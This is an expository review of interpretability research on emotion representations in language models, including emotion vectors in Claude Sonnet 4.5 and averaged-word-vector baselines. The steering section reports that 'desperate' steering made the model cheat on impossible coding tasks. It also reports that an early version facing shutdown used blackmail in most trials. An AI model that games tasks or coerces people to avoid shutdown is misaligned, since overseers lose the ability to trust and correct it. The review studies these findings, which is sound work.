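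Keeman also identifies two groups of texts that need extra care. Some loathing vignettes use dehumanising language, such as calling a child a "scheduling problem", which a model may associate with disgust. With the admiration and amazement vignettes, a probe might still detect interest instead of emotion. He suggests checking for this with the vivid neutral texts, but acknowledges that they don't fully solve the problem.

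Like the old set, the new one lacks independent ratings, and this is its largest remaining weakness. An emptied college fund might evoke rage in one reader and fear or sadness in another. Without ratings, when a probe's output differs from Keeman's label, we can't tell whether the probe is wrong or has detected an emotion that many readers would also see. The intended difference between moderate and strong vignettes also hasn't been checked against independent ratings.

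Two people separately labelled the sentences in CHIARO, and their average agreement was 0.827 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed most about fear and least about joy, the emotion on which GPT-5.5 also did worst, so some of the model's difficulty with joy may come from the texts. CHIARO had only two annotators, and the human score of 93.0 that Bommana and colleagues report is inflated because it compares the annotators with final labels they had agreed on. Even so, AIPsy-Affect would be considerably better if readers rated its texts in a similar way, including the neutral ones.

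The texts are also all in English and in the third person. Keeman notes that first-person texts might engage different processing in a model, and that testing this would need a separate set. He plans a version written by several clinicians, which would let researchers train a probe on some authors' texts and test it on others'.

### Use of the dataset so far

As of December 2026, no published studies seem to use AIPsy-Affect. The near-perfect detection scores that Keeman cites when introducing it come from the 96 earlier vignettes, so they are not a replication on the larger set.

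In May 2026, Keido Labs listed a related project called "Alexithymic Gemma" as coming soon. Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. Keido Labs plans to suppress the parts of a Gemma model that detect emotional significance and use clinical scoring guides to see how its behaviour changes. This could show whether the model uses what Keeman's probes detect.

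## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Keeman's vignettes and their neutral partners use different words, so vocabulary can always explain part of the difference between them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in some experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by changing only one number or word in a prompt. They also tracked emotion representations through the model's layers and from one speaker to another.

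### Stories that don't name their emotion

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories used to derive its emotion vectors. For each emotion, it wrote 1,200 stories, 12 on each of 100 topics. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. The model had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances.

All 171 emotions share the same topics. One topic is "A tenant receives an eviction notice", so calm and happy characters received eviction notices as well as desperate ones. Subtracting the average over all emotions therefore cancels much of the contribution of a topic's own words, which are one source of associated vocabulary.

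It doesn't cancel the words Claude chose to convey the emotion, which are often stock phrases. In four of the five sample stories about surprise, someone's jaw drops or mouth opens. Characters wipe their palms on their jeans in two of the five stories about nervousness, and again in stories about desperation and guilt. A vector built from such stories could partly represent conventional body language.

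The ban also didn't keep all emotion words out of the stories. One of the desperate stories mentions "fear", and in one of the happy stories a man's laugh is "surprised and delighted". "Delighted" is nearly a synonym of "happy" and is on the list of 171 emotions.

The last step in building the vectors removes the main directions of variation in neutral dialogues. These dialogues covered topics such as code, facts and office tasks, and the prompt for them ruled out emotional topics and even pleasantries. This step can therefore remove features of ordinary conversation, but it probably removes little of the vocabulary that goes with emotions, because the dialogues contain so little of it. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their main results also held without this step.

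The researchers acknowledge that some confounds from the stories probably remain. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, quotes their warning that the vectors may be "partially confounded by particular details of the settings". To check for the most obvious confound, the stories' plots, they added the vectors to the model's activations and asked it "What just happened?" The model usually replied that it had no context, and it didn't invent events from the stories. This is good evidence that the vectors don't carry whole plots, but they could still carry smaller details that accompany an emotion in the stories, such as sweaty palms.

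They also projected each vector onto the model's output vocabulary to see which tokens it makes more likely. The "desperate" vector promoted "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector promoted "grief", "tears" and "lonely". The stories about desperation were not allowed to use the word "desperate", yet their vector promoted it. However, a vector for associated vocabulary would probably do the same, and it should also promote words like "bankrupt" and "tears". Barenholtz found that averaged word vectors reproduce much of the decoding on stories written to the same rules.

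### Twelve prompts without the target word

To test the vectors on other text, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 short messages from a user, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. None contains its target word, but most contain other wording that conveys a feeling or a mood:

| Target emotion | Situation | Other affective wording |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | A daughter's first steps | "precious moments" |
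| Inspired | A documentary about rebuilding lives | "this motivation" |
| Loving | Thirty years of marriage | "grateful" |
| Proud | A son graduates top of his class | "celebrate" |
| Calm | Tea and rain | "quiet afternoon" |
| Desperate | Long unemployment and an eviction notice | "I don't know what to do anymore" |
| Angry | A coworker takes the credit for a project | "I want to scream" |
| Guilty | A forgotten birthday | "I feel terrible" |
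| Sad | A dog's death | None |
| Afraid | A break-in while the phone is dying | None |
| Nervous | A job interview | "all the ways it could go wrong" |
| Surprised | A friend's invented life story | "How do I even begin to process this?" |

The clearest problem is "grateful", which is one of the 171 emotion words. When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted their vectors into ten clusters, "grateful" landed in the same cluster as "loving". A user who writes "I feel terrible" doesn't name a specific emotion but does say that the feeling is bad, which rules out half of the options.

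They measured the activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply. The vectors generally matched their intended prompts. Hong (2026) repeated the test in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* with new stories and vectors on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller open model. The intended emotion scored highest of the 12 for nine of the prompts, compared with one expected from guessing.

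This is good evidence against the emotion-word account, at least for the prompts about the dog and the break-in. But as with Keeman's vignettes, associated vocabulary could also explain it. "Passed away", "break into" and "eviction notice" are strong clues on their own. If Claude learned during its original training that evictions go with desperation, the word "eviction" may point towards the "desperate" vector even though the shared story topics made it equally common in the stories for every emotion.

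All 12 prompts also activated the "loving" vector. Sofroniew and colleagues connect this to the model's tendency to reply with empathy, so their measurements at the colon probably partly reflect the tone of the coming reply.

### Changing only a number

The next test kept the wording fixed and changed only a number. One template was "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with doses from safe to dangerous. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that as the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Hong describes six templates in the original test, each measured on four emotions (afraid, happy, sad and calm). In a template about hours without food, "afraid" also rose with the number of hours.

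This is a stronger test than deleting emotion words because both versions have the same associated vocabulary, so any difference between them can only come from the number.

A simple word-score account has trouble even with the number. Suppose the reading for fear is a sum of fixed scores, one for each token:

$$f(\text{prompt})=\sum_t s(x_t)$$

Changing 1,000 to 8,000 then changes the reading by $s(8000)-s(1000)$, whatever the rest of the prompt says. If 8,000 mg of Tylenol is more frightening than 1,000 mg, walking 8,000 steps must be more frightening than walking 1,000, by exactly the same amount. The quantity to measure is therefore

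$$D=\big[f_{\text{Tylenol}}(8000)-f_{\text{Tylenol}}(1000)\big]-\big[f_{\text{steps}}(8000)-f_{\text{steps}}(1000)\big]$$

$D$ is zero for any sum of word scores. A rise in the Tylenol prompt alone doesn't show that $D$ is positive, because large numbers might be more alarming than small ones regardless of context. Templates in which a larger number is good news help test for this, and ideally both kinds of prompt would use the same numbers.

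A positive $D$ could still have a simpler explanation. Texts about overdoses mention large doses, so a model could learn to associate the combination of "8000", "mg" and "Tylenol" with alarm without working out anything about livers or safe limits. A person would also recognise an overdose from those three items in a shuffled list. The number test therefore shows at most that words combine in their effect on the vectors, not that their order matters or that the model would be right about a drug it has rarely read about.

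Hong's results for Llama were less consistent than the Tylenol example suggests. The trend went in the expected direction in 19 of 24 combinations of template and emotion, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The four emotions in a template tend to change together ("afraid" rises as "calm" falls), so these are closer to six independent tests than to 24. Twenty of the 24 trends were strong, with an absolute rank correlation above 0.7, but five trends went in the wrong direction, so at least one of those five must have been strong.

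The most convincing evidence in the study comes from a second prompt about Tylenol. The user feels "really great", has just taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. The two versions differ by only one digit, and nearly all the emotional wording is cheerful. The "terrified" vector was still more active for the larger dose, mainly in the later layers, and the difference was largest just before the reply. A detector of cheerful or fearful words would not be expected to respond differently to the two doses.

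However, this is only one pair of prompts, and the user in it isn't frightened. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vector reflects the model's assessment of the situation, not the speaker's feelings. In this case, "danger" would describe the vector as well as "terrified" does.

### Early layers follow words, later layers follow context

For most of their experiments, Sofroniew and colleagues read the vectors about two-thirds of the way through the network. They also compared layers and found that whether the vectors track emotion words or emotional meaning depends on the layer.

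In one pair of prompts, a user says their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the early layers, the emotion vector activations differed most at "hard" and "good" and hardly at all during the party description. In the late layers, the difference persisted through the description, and just before the reply the "happy" vector was much more active in the "good" version. So the late layers don't just respond to the current word. But "hard" and "good" are emotionally loaded words, and attention heads that copied their connotations forward would give the same result.

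The second Tylenol prompt doesn't have this weakness, because "1" and "8" have no such connotations. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that the early layers showed no clear difference at the digit itself. That is expected, because the model attends only to earlier tokens, and "mg" and "Tylenol" come after the digit. Without them, nothing indicates that the dose is dangerous. The differences that matter are at later tokens, where the text is identical and the danger is clear.

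Negation gave a similar pattern. At the emotion word in "feeling [X]" and "not feeling [X]", the early layers gave similar positive readings. By the late layers, the reading for the negated version had dropped to nearly zero, while the other stayed high. A fixed score for the word "not" could lower some of these readings but not all 171. Each vector is an emotion's mean minus the mean over all emotions, so the vectors add up to zero, and for any token vector $x$

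$$\sum_{e}v_e\cdot x=0$$

If "not" lowers the scores for some emotions, it must raise others. The scores for every emotion could therefore drop only if "not" interacted with the word it negates.

Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 16 scenarios in which one person has one emotion and a second person has another, followed by a sentence that refers to both people. When a word such as "her" referred back to a calm friend, the "calm" vector was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. Both emotion words are in the prompt, so a detector that averaged over the prompt's words would have shown both emotions whichever person the word referred to. The model evidently keeps track of which emotion belongs to whom. But these scenarios state the emotions, so the model may have retrieved the word "calm" for the right person without inferring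 the emotion from the situation.

The early layers in these experiments behaved much as the emotion-word and associated-vocabulary accounts predict. If early layers mostly register the connotations of words, a probe that separates emotional from neutral vignettes at layer 3 or 4 is more likely to be using those connotations. This casts some doubt on Keeman's interpretation of early detection, although the two studies used different models and Keeman trained new probes at every layer.

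### Whose emotion the vectors track

A vector that measured the emotional vocabulary of a conversation should give similar readings at the end of the user's message and just before the reply, since almost no words come between them. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight user messages that should each prompt a reply with a different emotion from the user's. In one, the user casually dismisses weeks of chest pain. Across these messages, the correlation between the two readings was only 0.11.

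The reading at the colon just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the average reading over the model's reply, compared with 0.59 for the reading at the end of the user's message. The vectors therefore seem to track the emotion relevant to the next few words, which is why Sofroniew and colleagues call them "local". At the colon, they reflect something closer to the tone of the planned reply than to the emotion in the message, which makes the results for the 12 prompts and the Tylenol doses harder to interpret.

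They then built new vectors from dialogues in which the two speakers had randomly assigned emotions. The direction for the current speaker's emotion was almost the same whether that speaker was the human or the assistant, and it resembled the direction from the stories. The direction for the other speaker's emotion was nearly perpendicular to the current speaker's. Replacing the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. So Claude doesn't have a single anger direction that is active whenever anyone in the conversation is angry.

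It's less clear what the "other speaker" directions represent. The vector for the other speaker's anger was most similar to the current speaker's vectors for "sorry" (cosine 0.355) and "guilty" (0.338), and adding it to the activations made the model apologise. The model may be representing the other person's anger and preparing a response. The vocabulary of apology may also account for much of the similarity, because people often say "I'm sorry" to an angry person and the researchers measured these directions on the replies. They caution that their synthetic dialogues may have introduced confounds.

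Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a lasting emotional state that a character keeps even when talking about something else. They trained a 15-way classifier on five kinds of dialogue, including some in which a speaker hides an emotion. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy was 71–83% for four of the kinds and 39% for the fifth, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But the natural documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and they concluded that the classifier had probably overfitted to quirks of its training data. A preamble to each dialogue had named the speaker's real emotion, so the classifier may also have relied on traces of that word.

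A related experiment found a usable signal in dialogues where a speaker felt one emotion and displayed another, such as staying calm with a coworker after being passed over for promotion. The "anger" vector from these dialogues was active on sentences such as "I am not angry" when the context suggested otherwise, and it had very little overlap with the "angry" vector from the stories. The model therefore has different directions for open anger and denied anger, even if both texts contain the word "angry". Vectors of this type were harder to interpret for positive emotions, and Sofroniew and colleagues could not explain why they were also active on some strongly positive prompts.

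### Steering and preferences

The vectors affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which ranged from being "trusted with something important" to helping to defraud elderly people. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, like those used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher ($r=0.71$), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower ($r=-0.74$).

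The researchers then added emotion vectors to the activations for half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the average score of the steered activities by 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change an activity's chance of being chosen over a previously equal rival from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile".

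Over the 35 vectors they tried, the size of this shift closely followed the vector's original correlation with the model's preferences ($r=0.85$). The vectors that best predicted a preference also tended to change it most when added, which would be unlikely if the correlations were accidental. The 0.85 doesn't measure how strongly emotions influence choices.

None of this settles what the vectors encode. Suppose that an emotion vector is a mixture of a direction $m$ for emotional meaning and a direction $w$ for associated vocabulary, so that $v=am+bw$. If $g$ is the direction in which activations most increase the preference for an activity, the effect of a small push along $v$ is approximately

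$$g\cdot v = a\,(g\cdot m)+b\,(g\cdot w)$$

The experiment measures only the sum. Its result would be the same if the whole effect came from $w$, because making an activity's description seem full of pleasant words could also make the activity more attractive.

When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model with the "blissful" vector and asked it to describe defrauding the elderly, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity" at a strength of 0.3. At 0.5, it no longer mentioned fraud and talked about making someone's day brighter. The preference experiment also used a strength of 0.5, so in some trials the model may have misread the activity it chose. Steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers, although the correlations with preference were about the same throughout the network, so being able to read an emotion at a given layer doesn't show that the model uses it there.

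The link between emotion vectors and preferences also varies between models. Hong found a correlation of −0.96 in Llama, compared with 0.85 in Claude, and steering shifted Llama's preferences by only a few Elo points. Hong attributes the reversal to Llama suppressing unsafe activities under positive steering. In Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, activations on preferred tasks correlated with how intense an emotion was, but only inconsistently with how pleasant it was.

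Peiris argues that the vectors may track situations. People describe an agent's situation as desperate when the agent is running out of options under pressure, so a vector built from stories about desperation would track that situation even if the model had no separate representation of the emotion. Steering would still work if the situation and the emotion usually occur together. The second Tylenol prompt fits this view well, since the situation was dangerous and the user was happy.

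Some of Peiris's evidence is less persuasive. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards "desperate", it cheated more often on impossible coding tasks while its reasoning stayed calm. Peiris takes the calm reasoning as a sign that desperation didn't cause the cheating, because a desperate agent should sound desperate. But in the same study, an early version of the model that was about to be shut down resorted to blackmail in 72% of trials with "desperate" steering and 22% without it, and the steered model's reasoning did become frantic.

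If Peiris is right, the vectors still respond to meaning and not just to words, but they track situations, such as danger or a lack of options, rather than emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* reaches a compatible conclusion from psychology. It argues that human emotions vary between people and occasions, so a single consistent vector for fear looks more like a learned concept of fear than an emotional process.

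## How far averaged word vectors get on the same tasks

Barenholtz makes the strongest form of the lexical objection, which is that even when emotion words are banned from a story, the remaining vocabulary may be enough for a decoder. In one of Claude's stories about desperation, for example, a man's wife has left him, he has lost his job and he faces arrest.

Barenholtz replaced the language model with a lookup table and ran the same kind of analysis to find out how much such vocabulary can explain.

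### The baseline, step by step

1. Split the text into words and look up each word's fixed vector of 300 numbers. Skip any word that isn't in the table.
2. Average the vectors, which discards word order.
3. Use these averages in place of activations to build a direction for each emotion and score new stories, as in the Claude study (a difference of means, cleaned with neutral dialogues).

Barenholtz used three published sets of vectors: GloVe, Word2Vec (trained on about 100 billion tokens of news) and fastText.

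A toy example with two dimensions shows how this can work. Suppose the first number measures how often a word occurs near talk of mourning, and the second how often it occurs near talk of conflict. (The dimensions of real word vectors have no such labels.) "Grief" is (0.9, 0.1) and "rage" is (0.1, 0.9). A story contains four content words:

| Word | Mourning | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| urn | 0.8 | 0.0 |
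| photograph | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| untouched | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| coffee | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Average** | **0.40** | **0.075** |

The average has a cosine of 0.997 with "grief" and 0.29 with "rage", although the story contains neither word.

Now suppose that a second story, about a forged signature, averages (0.10, 0.35). Without the cleaning, the direction for grief as opposed to rage is

$$v = (0.40,\ 0.075)-(0.10,\ 0.35)=(0.30,\ -0.275)$$

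The two stories score 0.10 and −0.07 on this direction. A new story with the words "coffin" (0.9, 0.0), "rain" (0.2, 0.1), "shoes" (0.1, 0.0) and "taxi" (0.0, 0.1) averages (0.30, 0.05) and scores 0.08, so the decoder classifies it as grief. This is correct even though the new story shares no words with the first, because "coffin" and "urn" have similar vectors. A list of words from the training stories would not capture that similarity.

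The decoder also makes mistakes because a word like "urn" has the same vector whether it refers to an urn for ashes or for coffee. A catalogue entry with "urn", "coffee", "steel" (0.0, 0.1) and "warranty" (0.0, 0.1) averages (0.225, 0.075) and scores 0.05, which is closer to the grief story than to the rage story.

### Emotions in stories that don't name them

Anthropic has not released the Claude stories, so Barenholtz used a replication by Foluso Ogunlana. Ogunlana gave the prompt from Sofroniew and colleagues to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model than Claude, and had it write texts covering 12 emotions and 100 topics. Of the 1,300 generated texts, 493 were discarded, almost all because they named an emotion, leaving 709 stories and 98 neutral dialogues. The same quarter of the topics was kept for testing for every emotion, so recognising a topic from training could not help.

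Barenholtz built the directions in two ways. The first used the training stories, as in the steps above. The second used no stories at all: the direction for grief, say, would be the static vector for "grief" minus the average vector for the other 11 emotion words. Both methods were tested on the same 188 stories:

| Word vectors | AUROC, built from stories | Accuracy, built from stories | AUROC, built from emotion words | Accuracy, built from emotion words |
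|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.838 | 41.5% | 0.752 | 27.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.873 | 48.4% | 0.779 | 33.0% |
| fastText | 0.876 | 51.1% | 0.802 | 31.4% |
| Guessing | 0.500 | 8.3% | 0.500 | 8.3% |

The AUROC measures how well one emotion is distinguished from the other 11, and the accuracy is how often the right emotion is picked out of 12. The accuracies are imprecise because there are so few test stories (the 95% interval for fastText is 45% to 57%), but all of them are far above the 11.2% that would come from always choosing the most common emotion in the test set.

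The results for the emotion words are more surprising. Qwen wrote both the training and the test stories, so a decoder built from stories could succeed by learning Qwen's habits. If Qwen's nervous characters always wipe their palms on their jeans, "palms" and "jeans" will mark nervousness in both sets. A direction built from the word "nervous" alone can't have learned such habits from the stories. Its success means that the stories contain many words that occur near "nervous" in ordinary news and encyclopedia text.

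The emotion words alone account for 75–80% of the improvement over guessing when it is measured by AUROC, but only 54–62% when it is measured by accuracy. Barenholtz's claim that they reproduce most of the signal therefore depends on the measure.

A separate test used the Reddit comments in GoEmotions, which are labeled for 27 emotions. Averaged word vectors reached an AUROC of 0.79–0.82. Barenholtz then removed every comment containing any of 244 words (the names of the emotions, their synonyms and related forms) from both the training and test data. This removed about a quarter of the comments, and the AUROC fell by only about 0.01.

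So most of what the word vectors pick up in these comments doesn't come from emotion words. But people on Reddit often express emotion directly without naming it. Comments with "lol" or "congrats" may well have survived the filter, and those words are very different clues from an urn on a kitchen table. The 709 stories are closer to Keeman's vignettes in this respect.

### The same baseline for pain

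*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) looks for a direction that represents pain in 25 open models. Its main set has 200 short sentences. Half describe pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger", and half describe something related but not painful, such as footsteps getting closer. Each sentence ends with "I feel:".

An independent review of the study found that keyword counts and similar surface features separated the two halves with an AUROC of at most 0.73, and concluded that the models were not relying on vocabulary. That conclusion was premature, because the review tested only weak word-based features. Barenholtz got 0.85–0.88 with averaged word vectors, which closes about half the gap between the surface features and the language models, which scored 0.91–1.00.

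Averaged word vectors pass one control in the pain study that looks like a good test of meaning. The control describes injuries while stating that the person feels no pain, and both the models and the averaged vectors give these sentences much lower pain scores. Words that describe numbness presumably have vectors some distance from words that describe agony, so the decoder can lower the score without representing that one part of the sentence cancels another.

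The language models do better on other controls. Averaged vectors barely distinguish pain from intense positive experiences (0.66–0.71), while the pain direction separates the two in every language model. Tagliabue and colleagues have since run their own version of the baseline, scoring 0.84–0.88 on the main sentences. They also built a second pain direction from sentences with a more rigid template. The two directions had an average cosine of 0.61 in the language models and 0.14–0.30 in the word vectors. The language models' pain direction therefore depends less on sentence wording than the word vectors' does.

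Tagliabue and colleagues also rewrote the sentences in the third person. The language models' average pain score fell from 0.84 to −0.07, and the score fell in all 25 models. It rose in two of the four sets of word vectors, hardly changed in the third and fell in the fourth. They conclude that the language models register whose pain it is.

This is suggestive, but a fixed score for each pronoun could produce the same drop. If "my" scores higher than "her" on the pain direction, every third-person sentence will score lower than its first-person version, whether it is about a knife wound or a train. The drop would be stronger evidence if it were larger for painful sentences than for neutral ones.

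The results of a comparison of 420 conversations are harder to explain with averaged word vectors. In the language models, conversations with harm aimed at the model scored about one standard deviation higher on the pain direction than conversations about a user's suffering. In the word vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. Both kinds of conversation are full of distress, which is probably why averaging their words doesn't reliably separate them.

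### What surviving a ban on emotion words shows

Averaged word vectors can't represent contextual meaning, yet they pass the tests that were meant to rule out a lexical explanation. A language model that passes the same tests may represent contextual meaning, but passing them doesn't establish that it does.

Keeping the situation the same in both texts doesn't solve the problem either. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write over two million stories about 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as compassion and cruelty. Each story is matched with one about the opposite that has the same premise, characters and genre. Even so, "sorry" appears in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one.

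Scherbakov and colleagues tested how well the opposites could be told apart from words alone. They used TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives less weight to words that appear in many texts. Unlike word vectors, TF-IDF counts don't show which words are related. A classifier using these counts had a median AUROC of 0.986 over all 1,036 pairs on stories it had not seen. Vectors from three language models scored 0.985–0.997 when built from a similar number of stories, though those stories were in five languages.

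Scherbakov and colleagues then replaced the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten pairs with fillers like "thing" and "place", and extracted the vectors again from Qwen3-8B. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.94–0.98 with the originals. They take this as a sign that the vectors capture the concept and not just its typical vocabulary.

I don't think it shows this. If the difference in vocabulary is spread over hundreds of words, deleting 60 will leave most of it in place, and a direction built from averaged word vectors might survive just as well. Rerunning the word counts on the stories with the fillers would test this. If the counts still separate the opposites, the vectors could still be tracking words.

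### What the baseline leaves open

A decoder that works on averaged word vectors doesn't show that a language model works the same way. People would also guess the emotions in these stories well, and nobody concludes that they do it by averaging words. Barenholtz claims only that successful decoding is consistent with both explanations.

Barenholtz also didn't score a language model on the 709 stories, so we don't know whether a model's activations would score close to the emotion result of 0.88 or far above it. Keeman's probe scores can't tell us because they come from different texts and a different set of emotions. The stories may also be easier to decode than Claude's, because a small model probably uses more stock phrases, which help a decoder that sees only words.

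*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) compared word counts with model activations on 4,000 short descriptions of situations, each labelled with one of ten emotions. A classifier using weighted word counts (TF-IDF) identified the right emotion for 54.6% of the test descriptions, and a probe on layer 11 of Llama 3.2 3B did so for 63.6%. Guessing would give 10%, so word counts achieved 83% of the probe's improvement over guessing. Some of the descriptions name a feeling ("I was scared when I saw a mountain lion"), which helps the word counts, and we can't tell how large the probe's lead would be without those descriptions.

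The lead is larger for sentiment. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 for TF-IDF and 0.97 for a method based on model activations. The paper attributes the difference to negation, sarcasm and other cases in which meaning depends on how words combine. Its example, "not bad", is a poor one, because this version of TF-IDF also counted pairs of neighbouring words and could have learned the phrase as a unit. Some of the lead may also come from capturing similarities in meaning between rare and common words, which static word vectors also do but TF-IDF doesn't.

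For the dates of historical figures, Barenholtz tested how much of a language model's lead comes from better word associations. Averaged GloVe vectors for a person's name explained 54% of the variation in year of death, and activations from Llama 2 7B explained 82%. But a static vector for the specific person, learned from the links and text around their Wikipedia article, explained 80%.

Nearly all of the model's advantage could come from identifying which person a name refers to and which words go with that person. The model still has to infer this from the name, whereas the static vectors were given the answer. No such comparison exists for emotions yet. One might use a separate vector for each sense of a word, so that an urn of ashes and a coffee urn no longer share a vector. Researchers can also use a model's own input embeddings as the baseline, as Hollowell does for Gemma 2, which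 at least avoids comparing vectors learned from very different amounts of text.

Barenholtz acknowledges that the averaged-vector baseline can't test the prompts in which only a number changes, and that it has no bearing on steering. Barenholtz thinks both kinds of experiment are the most likely to reveal something about the model itself.

### Keeman's vignettes

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published results for averaged word vectors on either Keeman's original 96 vignettes or the larger set. This is the most useful experiment still to be done on the vignettes.

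Keeman concluded from the keyword check in the first study that the probes' success "cannot be attributed to surface-level lexical cues" available to sentiment classifiers that ignore word order. This conclusion doesn't follow for a classifier that encodes which words are related.

The same goes for the lexicon checks on Keeman's larger set. Raji and de Melo (2021), in *Guilt by Association*, estimated how strongly individual words are associated with particular emotions. Estimates from static word vectors matched human ratings far better than the best emotion lexicons did. A text can therefore score as neutral on a lexicon and still contain many emotional associations.

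It is also easier to get a high score on a vignette than on a short sentence, because a vignette contains more words. Suppose that each word in a text adds a little evidence, with an average difference of $\delta$ between emotional and neutral texts and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the words are independent, the average over $n$ words separates the two groups by

$$d=\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

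standard deviations, and the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, as before. An AUROC of 0.86, about what averaged vectors achieved on the pain sentences, corresponds to $d=1.53$. With four times as many words, $d$ doubles and the AUROC rises to 0.985. With ten times as many, it is above 0.999.

The vignettes average about 116 words, well over ten times the length of a sentence like the one about the knife, so weak clues from individual words could add up to a near-perfect detection score. Length alone doesn't predict such a score, though, because the words aren't independent and most of them are probably less revealing than "knife" or "slices".

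If averaged vectors also scored around 0.99, the perfect scores of Keeman's probes would be no evidence for contextual meaning. A score around 0.8 would leave a substantial gap to explain, and it would be worth testing whether scrambling the vignettes removes it. The comparison for the eight separate emotions might be more informative, since the probes' scores there are less than perfect.

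## Gemma 2 27B: what the word embeddings contain and what the layers add

Hollowell compared words alone with a language model's activations on the same emotional stories, which Barenholtz had not done. The study used Gemma 2 27B and 205,200 new stories to repeat the analysis of Claude's emotion vectors. Much of the structure was already present in Gemma's input embeddings, before any layer. The main exception was arousal, which is how activated rather than calm an emotion is.

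### The repeat of the Claude study

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the new stories from the original prompt. Hollowell read 300 of them and found that none contained the word for its intended emotion and 298 clearly conveyed that emotion, although nobody else checked these judgements. Hollowell then ran the stories through the base version of Gemma, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, so its emotion vectors can't be a by-product of that training.

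Hollowell otherwise kept as close as possible to the original method, which matters because emotion vectors can depend heavily on how they are extracted. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) changed eight details of an extraction procedure, such as the number of prompts and the token position, and found that sets of emotion vectors from the same model were then almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of 0.02–0.03). With one procedure for all models, the correlations between five model families were 0.74–0.92.

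Psychologists often place emotions on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated). Terror and gloom are both unpleasant, but gloom is much calmer. Hollowell looked for these scales with principal component analysis. The first component is the direction along which the 171 emotion vectors vary most, and the second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation. The method uses no human ratings, so its components need not match them.

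Human ratings from 1977 cover 45 of the 171 emotions. At layer 31, about two-thirds of the way through the network, the first component correlated with valence at 0.72 and the second with arousal at 0.67. The figures for Claude were 0.81 and 0.66. With only 45 rated emotions, the 95% intervals for Gemma are wide (0.54–0.85 for valence and 0.48–0.80 for arousal), and both Claude figures fall inside them.

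### Before any layer runs

For the baseline, Hollowell averaged the starting vectors of the tokens in the same stories, which ignores word order, as an average of GloVe vectors does. The later steps were the same as for layer 31.

| | Input embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Share of variation in valence ratings explained | 23% | 52% |
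| Correlation with human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Share of variation in arousal ratings explained | 3% | 45% |
| Cosine between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cosine between "joyful" and "happy" | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Similarity of the whole geometry to layer 31 | 0.88 | 1 |

The shares are the squares of the correlations. To get the last row, Hollowell calculated the cosine $c_{ij}$ between every pair of emotion vectors, once for the embeddings and once for layer 31, and then compared the two tables of cosines:

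$$S=\frac{\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}^{\text{emb}}\,c_{ij}^{31}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(c_{ij}^{\text{emb}})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(c_{ij}^{31})^2}}$$

$S$ is high for the embeddings or a layer if the emotions that are close together there are also close together at layer 31. It was 0.88 for the embeddings and barely rose over the first 22 layers, nearly half of the network, averaging 0.89 over the first 12 and 0.90 over the next ten. It then climbed steeply over layers 22–26 and was almost 1 from layer 27. $S$ can be high even when arousal is missing, because the second component accounts for only 13% of the variation at layer 31.

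Each emotion vector averages over 1,200 stories, so even a slight difference in word frequency will show up clearly, although it might be useless for classifying a single story. The 88% figure therefore doesn't mean that the embeddings are 88% as good at recognising emotions.

The geometry may also reflect Claude's writing as much as how Gemma processes it. Claude presumably uses similar words for frightened and scared characters, so any method that registers words will place the two emotions together. In a follow-up on six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell split the story topics into two halves and tried to match each emotion's average in one half with its average in the other. Using word counts alone, the match was correct about 88% of the time among 171 emotions, whether or not the single-word emotion names were included. Matching emotion vectors from two different models in the same way was correct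 87–92% of the time.

Hollowell concludes that the geometry is "substantially inherited from lexicon and corpus", which is fair for the general arrangement of the emotions. The increase in the valence correlation from 0.48 to 0.72 is harder to interpret, because Hollowell didn't measure whether the layers strengthen a direction that the embeddings already contain or build a different one that also tracks valence.

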